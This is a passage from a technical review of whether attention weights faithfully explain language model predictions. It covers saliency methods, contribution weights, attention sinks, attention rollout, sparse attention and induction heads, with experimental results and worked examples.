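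The results depended heavily on how far the encoder mixes information. Decisions flipped much sooner in models whose encoder reaches only two words to either side than in recurrent ones, and sooner still in models with no encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the formula above, because a recurrent network that spreads the evidence across a text makes its hidden states more alike. Serrano and Smith did not test transformers, but a transformer mixes information at every layer, so there is little reason to expect it to behave like the models without an encoder.

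Some current systems are closer to the favourable case. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and presents the sentences with the highest attention weights as the ones "most responsible" for each prediction. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector without seeing the others, so a weight on a sentence applies to that sentence alone, although the weights still don't show what the classifier does with the vector.

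### Tasks in which attention does more

These experiments all classify single texts, where Vashishth and colleagues found attention less informative than in tasks with two texts. They argued that it also does less there. A single-text classifier usually has no changing query and computes each score from one hidden state and fixed learned parameters, so attention only scales positions up or down before averaging them. The recurrent network could do much of that by making some hidden states larger than others.

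In translation, the query changes with every word the network writes, so attention lets the network draw on different source words at each step. With equal weights, it would receive the same average of the source sentence every time, which is close to the single fixed vector that attention was invented to replace. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) summarize evidence that equal weights substantially degrade translation, while random weights barely affect text classification. Similarly, DistilBERT lost much of its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another in the uniform-weights test.

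Replacing every weight at once can show that a model needs attention, but not that its output depended on the most heavily weighted word in a particular heatmap. Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English system translated well even though its attention was apparently one position off, and it would presumably have done badly with equal weights. Faithful heatmaps are more likely in tasks where the model needs attention, but checking whether a heatmap is faithful still requires masking individual positions.

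Bastings and Filippova also report a more radical objection. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten argued in 2020 that attention can't be a causal explanation at all, because a causal explanation requires changing one thing while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do with attention in a neural network. They have a point, since the weights must sum to 1. When the first word in the three-word example is silenced, the second word's weight triples, and that increase causes nearly all of the change in the output. But this is a reason to describe the intervention exactly, rather than to reject causal explanations. Serrano and Smith held everything before the attention layer fixed and let everything after it change, as intended.

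### Pushing attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied models that generate text and gave some positions extra attention instead of silencing them. They chose function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, because earlier work had suggested that these help a model carry information forward from the preceding text.

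They added a bonus δ to the score of every function word, in every head and layer, before the softmax:

eᵢⱼ + δ if token j is a function word, and eᵢⱼ otherwise

The largest bonus tested, 2, raises a function word's weight about 7.4-fold relative to that of a word without the bonus. Its share of the total rises much less, presumably because so many tokens get the same bonus. Average attention to function words five tokens back rose 16% in Meta's OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

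| Model | Random seeds | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by up to 2.82 points at short distances, worse by up to 1.53 at long ones, about zero overall |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5.03 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation that happens elsewhere. They think a function word helps because of what its hidden state has computed, and that extra attention to it adds little.

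The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and two random seeds are too few to establish either a null effect or a harmful one. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so they can't be sure that it occurred at 40 to 90 tokens, where a lack of improvement would matter most. The outcome measure is also unclear. They report the effects in percentage points of "degradation", but their only formula for it measures how far attention falls with distance, not how well the model predicts.

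Dangal and Shakya tested retrieval separately, without the bonus. Each trial put four similar facts about people with invented names into a text, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. Attention falls off most steeply in GPT-2, less in Llama and least in OPT, so this ranking is what the paper's attention measurements would predict, although Dangal and Shakya present the gap between OPT and Llama as the opposite. The three models differ in many other ways, so these results can't settle whether the attention measurements predict retrieval.

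Even a well-measured null result would support only a narrow conclusion. The bonus went to function words in general, whether or not a particular one mattered to the prediction. A model may depend heavily on its attention to a name or a date even if extra attention to "of" and "the" doesn't help.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that if attention needs this much checking, a developer might do better with a method designed to measure importance. They noticed that papers on attention as explanation seldom stated a goal or a user. In their reading, the implied goal was usually to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a model developer who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They saw no compelling reason to prefer attention for that goal and user.

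Their main reason is that most saliency methods follow the computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point along the way. They add that researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, and might as well use the gradients instead. They also note that saliency methods recover word alignments in translation better than attention does, even though people first plotted attention weights to show these alignments.

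Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. A gradient measures only sensitivity to small changes, whereas saliency is how much the word contributed to this output. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods Neely and colleagues tested, estimates saliency by starting from a neutral input b, such as a row of blanks, and moving in m small steps to the real input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average over the m steps of the gradient for word i)

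Suppose a model's output rises one for one with an input until the input reaches 1, and then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which wrongly suggests that the input contributed nothing. But the gradient averages ½ along the path from 0 to 2. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Convenience is also a weak argument for using attention as an explanation. Bastings and Filippova point out that computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on IMDb reviews, Huang and Chan measured 0.31 seconds per review for attention and 0.63 for plain gradients, though Integrated Gradients took 6.45.

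Bastings and Filippova argue convincingly against attention but less convincingly for saliency methods. They concede that some saliency methods are unreliable, that methods based on deleting words produce unnatural text, and that a list of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". The following year, Neely and colleagues reported low correlations among saliency methods on DistilBERT, so a developer who gives up attention must choose among methods that disagree. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention may be useful for other goals and users. They cite a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with attention trained under supervision than with random or ordinary attention.

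### Training models to have more faithful attention

Other researchers tried to make attention weights better explanations by changing how models are trained. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found that a recurrent network's hidden states are often very similar, so they trained the network to make them more diverse. Bastings and Filippova report that silencing highly attended positions then flipped decisions more easily. The formula for the shift predicts this, because more diverse hidden states make r − h larger. Also in 2020, Tutek and Šnajder added a training objective that ties each hidden state more closely to its own word, so that the weight on a position is better evidence about the word there.

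Both methods were for recurrent networks. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, wanted one that would work with any encoder, including BERT. Their model learns a score s for each word in the vocabulary, which is the same wherever the word appears, and multiplies it into the weighted sum:

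c = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

The score has the same role as the fixed word scores in logistic regression. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained models with five encoders and two forms of attention on five data sets, and accuracy stayed about the same. They then deleted words from the text, which is a stricter test than setting their attention weights to zero. The table compares ordinary models with the simplest version of the new method, with results averaged over encoders and data sets.

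| Words ranked by | Form of attention | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word | Share of words deleted before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 2014 form | 8.4% → 7.3% | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Attention weight | Dot product | 5.4% → 4.3% | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Weight × gradient | 2014 form | 11.7% → 14.0% | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient | Dot product | 8.2% → 11.8% | 0.41 → 0.21 |

Most of the improvement comes when the weights are multiplied by their gradients. An ordinary attention heatmap of the new model is slightly better at finding a set of decisive words and slightly worse at finding the most important one. This makes sense because the model now multiplies each hidden state by both α and s, and the heatmap shows only α, while the gradient with respect to α includes s.

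Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared weight times gradient in their new models with three other explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out, in ordinary models. They report that weight times gradient did better in 40 of 50 comparisons. Their training improved the other methods too in most cases, so part of the advantage comes from the model rather than the explanation method. A developer with a model already in use would have to replace it to benefit from any of these training methods.

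### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Attention has a mixed record in recent evaluations on larger language models. Huang and Chan deleted words in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. They averaged the results over two sentiment data sets and one data set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. A higher average is better.

| Words ranked by | Llama (8 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) |
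|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.261 |
| Plain gradients | 0.246 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 |

Attention beat all the standard gradient methods here. Only Value Zeroing, which blanks out each token's representation and measures the effect, came close, and it took 45 seconds per review on Llama. Attention's lead came from the sentiment data, however. On the yes-or-no questions, attention scored 0.239 on Llama, barely above random, while DeepLIFT scored 0.296. Vashishth and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect attention to do better on the questions than on sentiment, because answering a question about a passage involves two texts. But in a transformer, the last layer is only a small part of the attention that connects those texts.

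On Huang and Chan's corrected version of comprehensiveness, attention was no better than chance. It averaged 0.768 against 0.779 for random scores on one of the two models, and 0.507 against 0.499 on the other. But on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention had the best average for sufficiency and the second best for comprehensiveness. Its comprehensiveness score was 0.416, against 0.377 for random scores and 0.420 for Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients. How well attention does on one model and test therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well it will do on another.

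These tests all depend on damaging the text. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) avoided that in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* by building cases in which they knew where the answer came from. They gave a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, such as one that places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good heatmap should highlight that word.

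Sun and colleagues tested five models of up to 7 billion parameters, and scored each method by the reciprocal of the answer word's rank, so a word in first place scores 1 and a word in tenth place 0.1. When the prompt contained one contradictory passage, Integrated Gradients had a median score of 0.310 and blanking out one word at a time had 0.175. Attention from the last layer was worst, with an average of 0.147, even though they had picked the head in that layer with the most influence on the answer. With two such passages, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.436 and last-layer attention 0.162.

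A method can find the answer word without showing that the model relied on the passage. Sun and colleagues also measured how well the five highest scores predict whether a model answered from the passage or from memory. Integrated Gradients and last-layer attention each reduced the uncertainty by about 9%. In long prompts with two passages, all the methods showed a position bias. Attention-based methods favoured the earlier passage and the others favoured the later one, even after the researchers swapped the passages.

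The most accurate method overall, which Sun and colleagues call MechLight, also used attention weights. It searches all the layers for the head whose output most favours the model's answer over the competing answer, then displays that head's attention weights. It scored 0.345 with one passage and 0.526 with two, ahead of Integrated Gradients both times. It must be given both candidate answers beforehand, an advantage that a user often wouldn't have. Its heatmaps show attention weights, as the worst ones in the study do, but they are more accurate because MechLight chooses the head by what it adds to the answer, which depends on the values as well as the weights.

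## What an attention weight leaves out

A word with a high attention weight may have contributed little to the output, for two reasons. First, its value may be close to zero, as in the three-word example from the first section, where the first word gets 66.5% of the attention but adds only 0.067 to an output of 0.466. Second, in deep networks, the hidden state at each position holds information from many words, not just the word at that position.

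### The length of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, dealt with the first problem by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written with double bars. The vector here is the value after the output projection:

score = α × ‖v W_O‖

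Kobayashi and colleagues used this score to repeat Clark and colleagues' analysis of BERT, which had found heavy attention to the markers that separate passages. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to these markers when it has nothing useful to add, and the new measurements support this. Where the weight on a separator is large, the vector there tends to be short, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The two largely cancel, so the separators that dominate heatmaps of BERT's middle layers contribute little to the heads' output. The correlation was only −0.06 for tokens other than markers, commas and full stops.

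In BERT, rarer words tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight has almost no relation to its frequency (0.06). So BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words like "the" mainly by giving them short vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested their score on word alignment. They trained a German-to-English transformer five times, linked each English word to the German word with the highest score, and compared the links with alignments made by hand. To address the timing problem mentioned earlier, they also tried reading each word's alignment from the following step. The table gives the average error rate in the best layer.

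| Alignment read from | Weight alone | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|
| The step that produces the word | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| The following step | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Including the length helps in both rows, but changing the step helps more. With both changes, the transformer's alignments were slightly better than fast-align's (28.4%) but worse than GIZA++'s (21.0%). The layer that did best at the following step also had the largest average score, so someone could have picked it out without hand-made alignments.

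### The direction of the value

The length of a vector doesn't show whether it adds to the output or cancels part of it. In the three-word example, the third word has a value of −1, which has a length of 1. Kobayashi and colleagues' score for the word is therefore 0.090, although the word lowered the output by that amount.

Cunningham and Cirone take direction into account. Write ṽⱼ for the value at position j after the output projection, and o for the head's output, which is the sum of αⱼ ṽⱼ over all positions. They define the contribution weight of position j as

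cⱼ = (o · αⱼ ṽⱼ) / ‖o‖²

The dot product picks out the part of αⱼ ṽⱼ that lies along o, and dividing by ‖o‖² turns that part into a share of the output. Adding up the dot products for all positions gives o · o, which equals ‖o‖², so the contribution weights sum to 1. The dot product of two vectors is also the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which gives

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, ṽⱼ)

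The cosine is 1 if the value points the same way as the output, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the three-word example, every vector has a single entry, so the cosine can only be 1 or −1.

| Word | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.215 | 1 | 14% |
| Second | 0.245 | 4.292 | 1 | 105% |
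| Third | 0.090 | 2.146 | −1 | −19% |

The second word supplies more than the whole output because it also makes up for what the third word takes away.

The same formula works for a whole layer if o is the layer's output. The layer then has a single set of contribution weights that sums to 1 over all heads and positions, whereas each head has its own set of attention weights.

Real models can have gaps as large as the one in the example. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token of a text receives 71% of the attention on average but accounts for 14% of the contribution. The paper prints identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In a 1-billion-parameter version, the figures are 63% and 24%. Attention is a better guide for the other tokens. The attention weight alone explains 45% of the variance in their contribution weights, and the weight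 multiplied by the cosine explains 83%.

A position with a contribution weight of zero can still affect the answer. Suppose one position supplies the vector (0, 1) and the others together supply (3, −1), so the output is (3, 0). The first vector is at right angles to the output, so its contribution weight is zero. Without it, though, the output would be (3, −1), and a later layer that uses the second entry would get −1 instead of 0. Contribution weights describe how a head or layer formed its output, but not which parts of that output the rest of the network used.

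### Removing the positions with the highest scores

Cunningham and Cirone used removal tests on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B to check whether contribution weights identify the positions a model needs. The texts were school mathematics problems and educational web pages, cut off at 512 tokens. For each head, they averaged a position's score over all the positions that could attend to it. They then set the values at the highest-scoring positions to zero, one layer after another, and measured the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They repeated the test with the lowest-scoring positions. The first test corresponds to comprehensiveness and the second to sufficiency.

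In a comparison with raw attention weights and two scores that included length but not direction, contribution weights, with the sign ignored, did best in all four models and on both kinds of text. Raw attention did worst. Adding length improved the ranking, and adding direction improved it more.

These results exclude attention sinks, because Cunningham and Cirone never removed the first token or any token whose vector was nearly parallel to the first token's. When they dropped this rule in an appendix, the models collapsed as soon as they removed the most attended positions. Removing the positions with the largest contribution weights damaged the models more gradually. They conclude that ranking tokens by attention wrongly makes sinks appear the most critical.

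But under the paper's definition of comprehensiveness, a ranking is better if removing its top positions does more damage, so attention would have beaten contribution weights on this test if sinks had been included. Exempting sinks is reasonable if the aim is to find words whose meaning the model uses. The experiments are good evidence that contribution weights do this better, but much weaker evidence about tokens the model needs even though they have no meaning.

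### Why models have attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across such tokens while trying to reduce chatbots' memory use. A chatbot that runs for days can't store the keys and values of everything it has read, so they tried the obvious solution of keeping only the most recent ones, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

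| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model depends on having tokens at the start of the text, but it hardly matters which ones. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to 1. The head must therefore assign weight somewhere even when no position holds useful information. The extra weight tends to go to the first tokens because almost every later position can attend to them.

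This also explains why removing the first tokens does so much damage. If a sink holds most of a head's weight, removing it increases all the other weights, as removing the first word did in the three-word example.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task it studies, each text contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and at every other position it must output zero. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. The head needs the values of ordinary tokens for the average, so it can't make them zero. To output zero, it must put its weight on the first token, whose content never varies and whose value can safely be zero.

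A model can solve the task with no weight on the first token if it replaces the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to 1. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. The task is artificial, but some real heads behave similarly. One head in Gemma-7B, for instance, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

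Sinks are common enough to dominate many heatmaps. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. A heatmap that averages over such heads mostly shows spare weight placed on the first token.

### Whether sinks do anything

If a sink's value vector is close to zero, as at BERT's separators, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the output. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks in current language models also suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the values of ordinary tokens point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.2, while the value of the sink, the first token, points slightly away from them, at about −0.2. Many tiny weights on ordinary tokens would together push the output in their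 shared direction, and the sink's value counteracts this push.

If this is right, a head's output should be smallest in magnitude when the sink has slightly less than all the weight, and Cunningham and Cirone found this in LLaMA. For example, suppose a head's values are single numbers, with −0.1 for the sink and an average of 1 for the other tokens. With all the weight on the sink, the output is −0.1. With about 91% on the sink, its contribution cancels the others' and the output is zero. If the sink's value were zero instead, the output would keep shrinking until the sink had all the weight.

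They also shrank the first token's value towards zero in the layers that have sinks. Perplexity rose steadily, which is hard to explain if the sink does nothing, but this doesn't prove that cancellation is the reason. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that in Qwen3-4B the first token's hidden state is almost the same whatever the text. If LLaMA's is similar, the sink supplies a nearly constant vector, and later layers may have learned to rely on it. Removing that vector could then raise perplexity even if cancellation plays no part.

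Different heads may also use sinks differently. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, examined transformers that process images and found two kinds of sink in the same model, both of which appear in a heatmap as a dark vertical stripe. In early and middle layers, the sink's value vector was usually less than a fifth as long as other value vectors, and setting it to zero changed little. In deeper layers, the sink's value vector had an ordinary length, and the head sent nearly the same vector to every position. Removing that contribution changed the model's final representation of the image.

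Models that handle text, sound and video together provide similar evidence. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed heads one at a time and found that some heads with equally strong sinks had opposite effects on performance. Heavy attention to a sink therefore does not reliably show that a head is doing nothing. Knowing how a model builds a sink also does not settle what the sink is for. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces much of GPT-2's sink to specific parameters but leaves open whether the sink helps or harms the model.

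### Models with fewer sinks

One way to reduce sinks is to let a head's weights sum to less than 1. A variant of the softmax does this by adding 1 to the denominator:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(eₖ))

In the three-word example, the weights become 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083, and the remaining 0.083 goes to no word. If every score were very low, all the weights would be close to zero. Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model with this formula and found that it still needed several initial tokens to perform best. Putting the same trainable placeholder token at the start of every training text worked better. The model then needed only that token as its sink, which makes the sink easy to leave out of a heatmap.

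Another approach adds a gate, which scales each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current hidden state. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the softmax stays the same and the gate controls only how strongly the head contributes. When a head has nothing to add, its gate can close, so the head doesn't need a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gates eliminated sinks in language models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gates removed the idle sinks but increased the kind that send a shared vector to every position.

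Heatmaps of a gated model are likely to look cleaner, but they don't show the gate. A head whose gate is nearly closed could put sharp, plausible weights on a few words while adding almost nothing to the hidden state. In an ordinary model, a dark stripe over the first token would have been a possible sign that the head was adding little. A contribution weight for the whole layer can account for the gate, because the gate scales the vectors that the head adds.

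### Filtering sinks out of translation heatmaps

Sinks are also a problem for anyone who reads alignments from a translation model. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They used 1,000 English sentences for each of four African languages and added up the attention to the English tokens across all layers, heads and steps.

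| Translation into | Attention on words | On punctuation | On language tags | On end-of-sentence and other special markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 86.6% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 82.3% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% |

The end-of-sentence marker accounts for nearly all of the last column. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, words received 17% to 20% of the attention. The paper is inconsistent in places, and one passage puts the share for words at 30% to 35%, but even that would leave most of the attention on other tokens.

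Mutisya and Mugane kept only the weights on words and rescaled them to sum to 1. The average heatmap then had a clear diagonal, and individual heatmaps showed plausible links between words, including some where the word order differs. They judged these links by eye. Their main result, a rise in "similarity" from 36.7% to 70.7%, compares the attention with a perfectly even spread over the sentence. It was almost bound to rise once the largest spike was gone, and it doesn't measure alignment. To show that filtering improves alignments, they would have to score the links against hand-made ones, as Kobayashi and colleagues did.

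Filtering can also mislead. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translation model often attended to an end token when it relied little on the source sentence. Suppose such a model gives 95% of its weight to the end token and 5% to the German word for "gentlemen". After filtering, that word has 100% of the weight, and the heatmap no longer shows how little the model used the source. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would be safer, because it lowers the end token's score without raising the others.

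### How much of a word stays at its position

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attending to the first token helps a language model avoid mixing information from different positions too much. If so, the sinks that clutter heatmaps may also help keep each position tied to its own word.

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT's hidden states mix information from different input tokens, using 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens. For each hidden state, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input token, and expressed the responses as shares of their total. After the first layer, the token at the same position as the hidden state had a median share of 30.6%. The median fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last.

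The original token was still the largest contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers. Most of the other information came from nearby tokens. So a heatmap of a late layer often highlights roughly the right part of a text, even if the darkest word is not the one that mattered. But these are averages, and Brunner and colleagues found exceptions, such as the marker at the start of the input.

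In the same study, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn hidden states from the last layer back into input vectors, then picked the closest token in the same text. They recovered the right token 93% of the time. This is compatible with heavy mixing, because a hidden state needs only a trace of its own word to be told apart from a few dozen others. In the sentence about the chicken, the hidden state for "tired" could be easy to recognise even if most of the information in it was about the chicken. The words along the edge of a heatmap therefore label the positions correctly but only partly describe the information held there.

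### Tracing attention back to the input

To correct for mixing, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, followed attention back through the layers to the original words. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into a single grid of weights. It then allows for the part of the hidden state that carries over unchanged, by replacing each layer's grid W with

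A = ½ W + ½ I

where I is a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the grids of successive layers gives a score for each input word.

Suppose that in the first layer "it" gives 0.6 of its attention to "chicken", and in the second layer "tired" gives 0.8 of its attention to "it". Rollout halves these weights to 0.3 and 0.4. If this is the only route from "chicken" to "tired", multiplying them gives "chicken" a score of 0.12 for "tired". A heatmap of the second layer alone would show zero for "chicken".

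The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from one end to the other. The narrowest pipe limits each route, so "chicken" would get 0.3. Attention flow takes far more computation than rollout on long texts.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They blanked out each word in turn and correlated its effect on the prediction with its score. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention reached 0.69 in the first layer, where each position's input represents only its own word, so on this task reading the first layer would have worked nearly as well as using rollout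 in the last.

The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT. On 100 examples from a film-review task, the scores' correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients are an imperfect standard, as earlier sections explained, but these results give little reason to trust rollout on that model.

Rollout's assumptions may explain why it works unevenly. It treats hidden states as mixtures in proportion to the attention weights, so it ignores the length and direction of the value vectors in every layer. It also ignores the feedforward networks and assumes that attention supplies half of each new hidden state. If most heads in a layer attend to an idle sink, attention adds very little, but rollout still attributes half of the new hidden state to attention and most of that half to the sink.

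Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens in models that generate text from left to right, because every later position can attend to them, and recommended correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and measured how precisely it picked out the relevant text in a question-answering data set. Rollout scored 23.1, and the paper's own method scored 73.7. Since the adaptation came from a paper proposing a competing method, it may not show rollout at its best. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses the method, states that rollout summarises movement through attention and doesn't track exactly how the hidden states change.

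### Why sparser attention doesn't help

Some researchers hoped to make heatmaps easier to interpret by training models to attend to fewer positions. Sparsemax, a replacement for the softmax, can give positions a weight of exactly zero. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the three-word example, it gives all the weight to the first word. The heatmap then has only one dark word and looks like a clear explanation.

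Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, pointed out that a word can still affect the calculation when its position has zero weight, because other hidden states may contain information about it. They trained recurrent networks and transformers on two film-review tasks and one newsgroup task. For each model, they measured how evenly the input words influenced a hidden state, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence).

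| Model | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.71–0.93 | 0.68–0.91 |
| Transformer | 0.48–0.76 | 0.46–0.72 |

Sparsemax hardly changed the spread, so a single heavily weighted position could still carry information from much of the text. On whole film reviews, making attention sparser also lowered its correlation with the measured importance of the input words. Meister and colleagues suggest that training for sparse attention may push a network to spread information across its hidden states before attention is applied. They also say that the words' influence on the prediction became more evenly spread as attention became sparser, but under their definition of sparsity, their published correlations show the opposite, so that claim is doubtful. The finding that sparse attention didn't correspond to a small set of important words doesn't depend on that claim.

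### Heatmaps that survive scrambling

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) report a failed attempt to use attention heatmaps to study how language models represent abstraction, for example whether some heads link "Labradoodle" to "dog". They followed the standard procedure of extracting the weights from every layer and head, drawing heatmaps and looking for links between related words. Then they tested the assumption that a hidden state still represents the word at its position. By the middle layers, the hidden states had become much less similar to the original word vectors, and the team concluded that explanations in terms of words no longer held.

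That conclusion is probably too strong. Brunner and colleagues also found that BERT's hidden states move away from their original vectors, and that identifying a word by its nearest input vector becomes less reliable after the fourth layer. Yet their trained map recovered most of the words from the last layer. A hidden state can change a lot and still encode its word in a different form, which a direct comparison of the two vectors would miss.

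Abdelhalim and colleagues' other test is harder to dismiss. They shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the heatmaps still seemed to show linguistic relations. If a heatmap can look meaningful even when the input is scrambled, a meaningful-looking heatmap for a normal sentence is poor evidence that the head tracks a real relation. The researchers give no scores for the scrambled heatmaps, so it isn't clear how many would have passed a stricter check, such as comparing each head's links with grammatical annotations and a fixed rule, as Clark and colleagues did.

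## Why a head attends where it does

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to "chicken" when it updates "it", and its links agree with grammatical annotations. The weight still doesn't show why the head links the two words. The head might match pronouns with nouns, or almost any word with the nearest animal, and either rule would produce the same weight in this sentence. The reason must lie in the score, which comes from comparing a query with a key, so researchers have tried to find out what in the two words' hidden states makes the score high.

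### Where to read and what to write

Elhage and colleagues made scores easier to study by dividing each head into two parts. A head has four learned matrices, but they act only in pairs:

eᵢⱼ = xᵢ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) xⱼᵀ / √d

what position j adds to position i = αᵢⱼ xⱼ (W_V W_O)

The raised T swaps rows and columns. The first pair, the query-key circuit, computes a score from two hidden states, which determines where the head reads. The second pair, the output-value circuit, determines what the head writes once a position has received weight.

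In a transformer with one attention layer and no feedforward networks, a head receives little more than the tokens' starting vectors. Elhage and colleagues could therefore calculate from the parameters alone which tokens attend to which, and which next tokens each attended token makes more likely. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each circuit can be written as a table of about 2.5 billion entries.

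The division also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It attends to "keep" both times, and its output depends only on "keep", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. A heatmap would show the link to "keep" but not the mistake.

### Induction heads

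In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. They named these induction heads.

A single layer can't normally do this. The score for B depends on the hidden states at B and at the second A, and at first the hidden state at B contains nothing about the token before it. A head in an earlier layer has to supply that information. The table uses the text A B C D A, with the model about to predict the sixth token.

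| Position | Token | What the earlier head adds | Match with the query at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing, since no token comes before | No |
| 2 | B | "The previous token was A" | Yes |
| 3 | C | "The previous token was B" | No |
| 4 | D | "The previous token was C" | No |
| 5 | A | "The previous token was D" | No |

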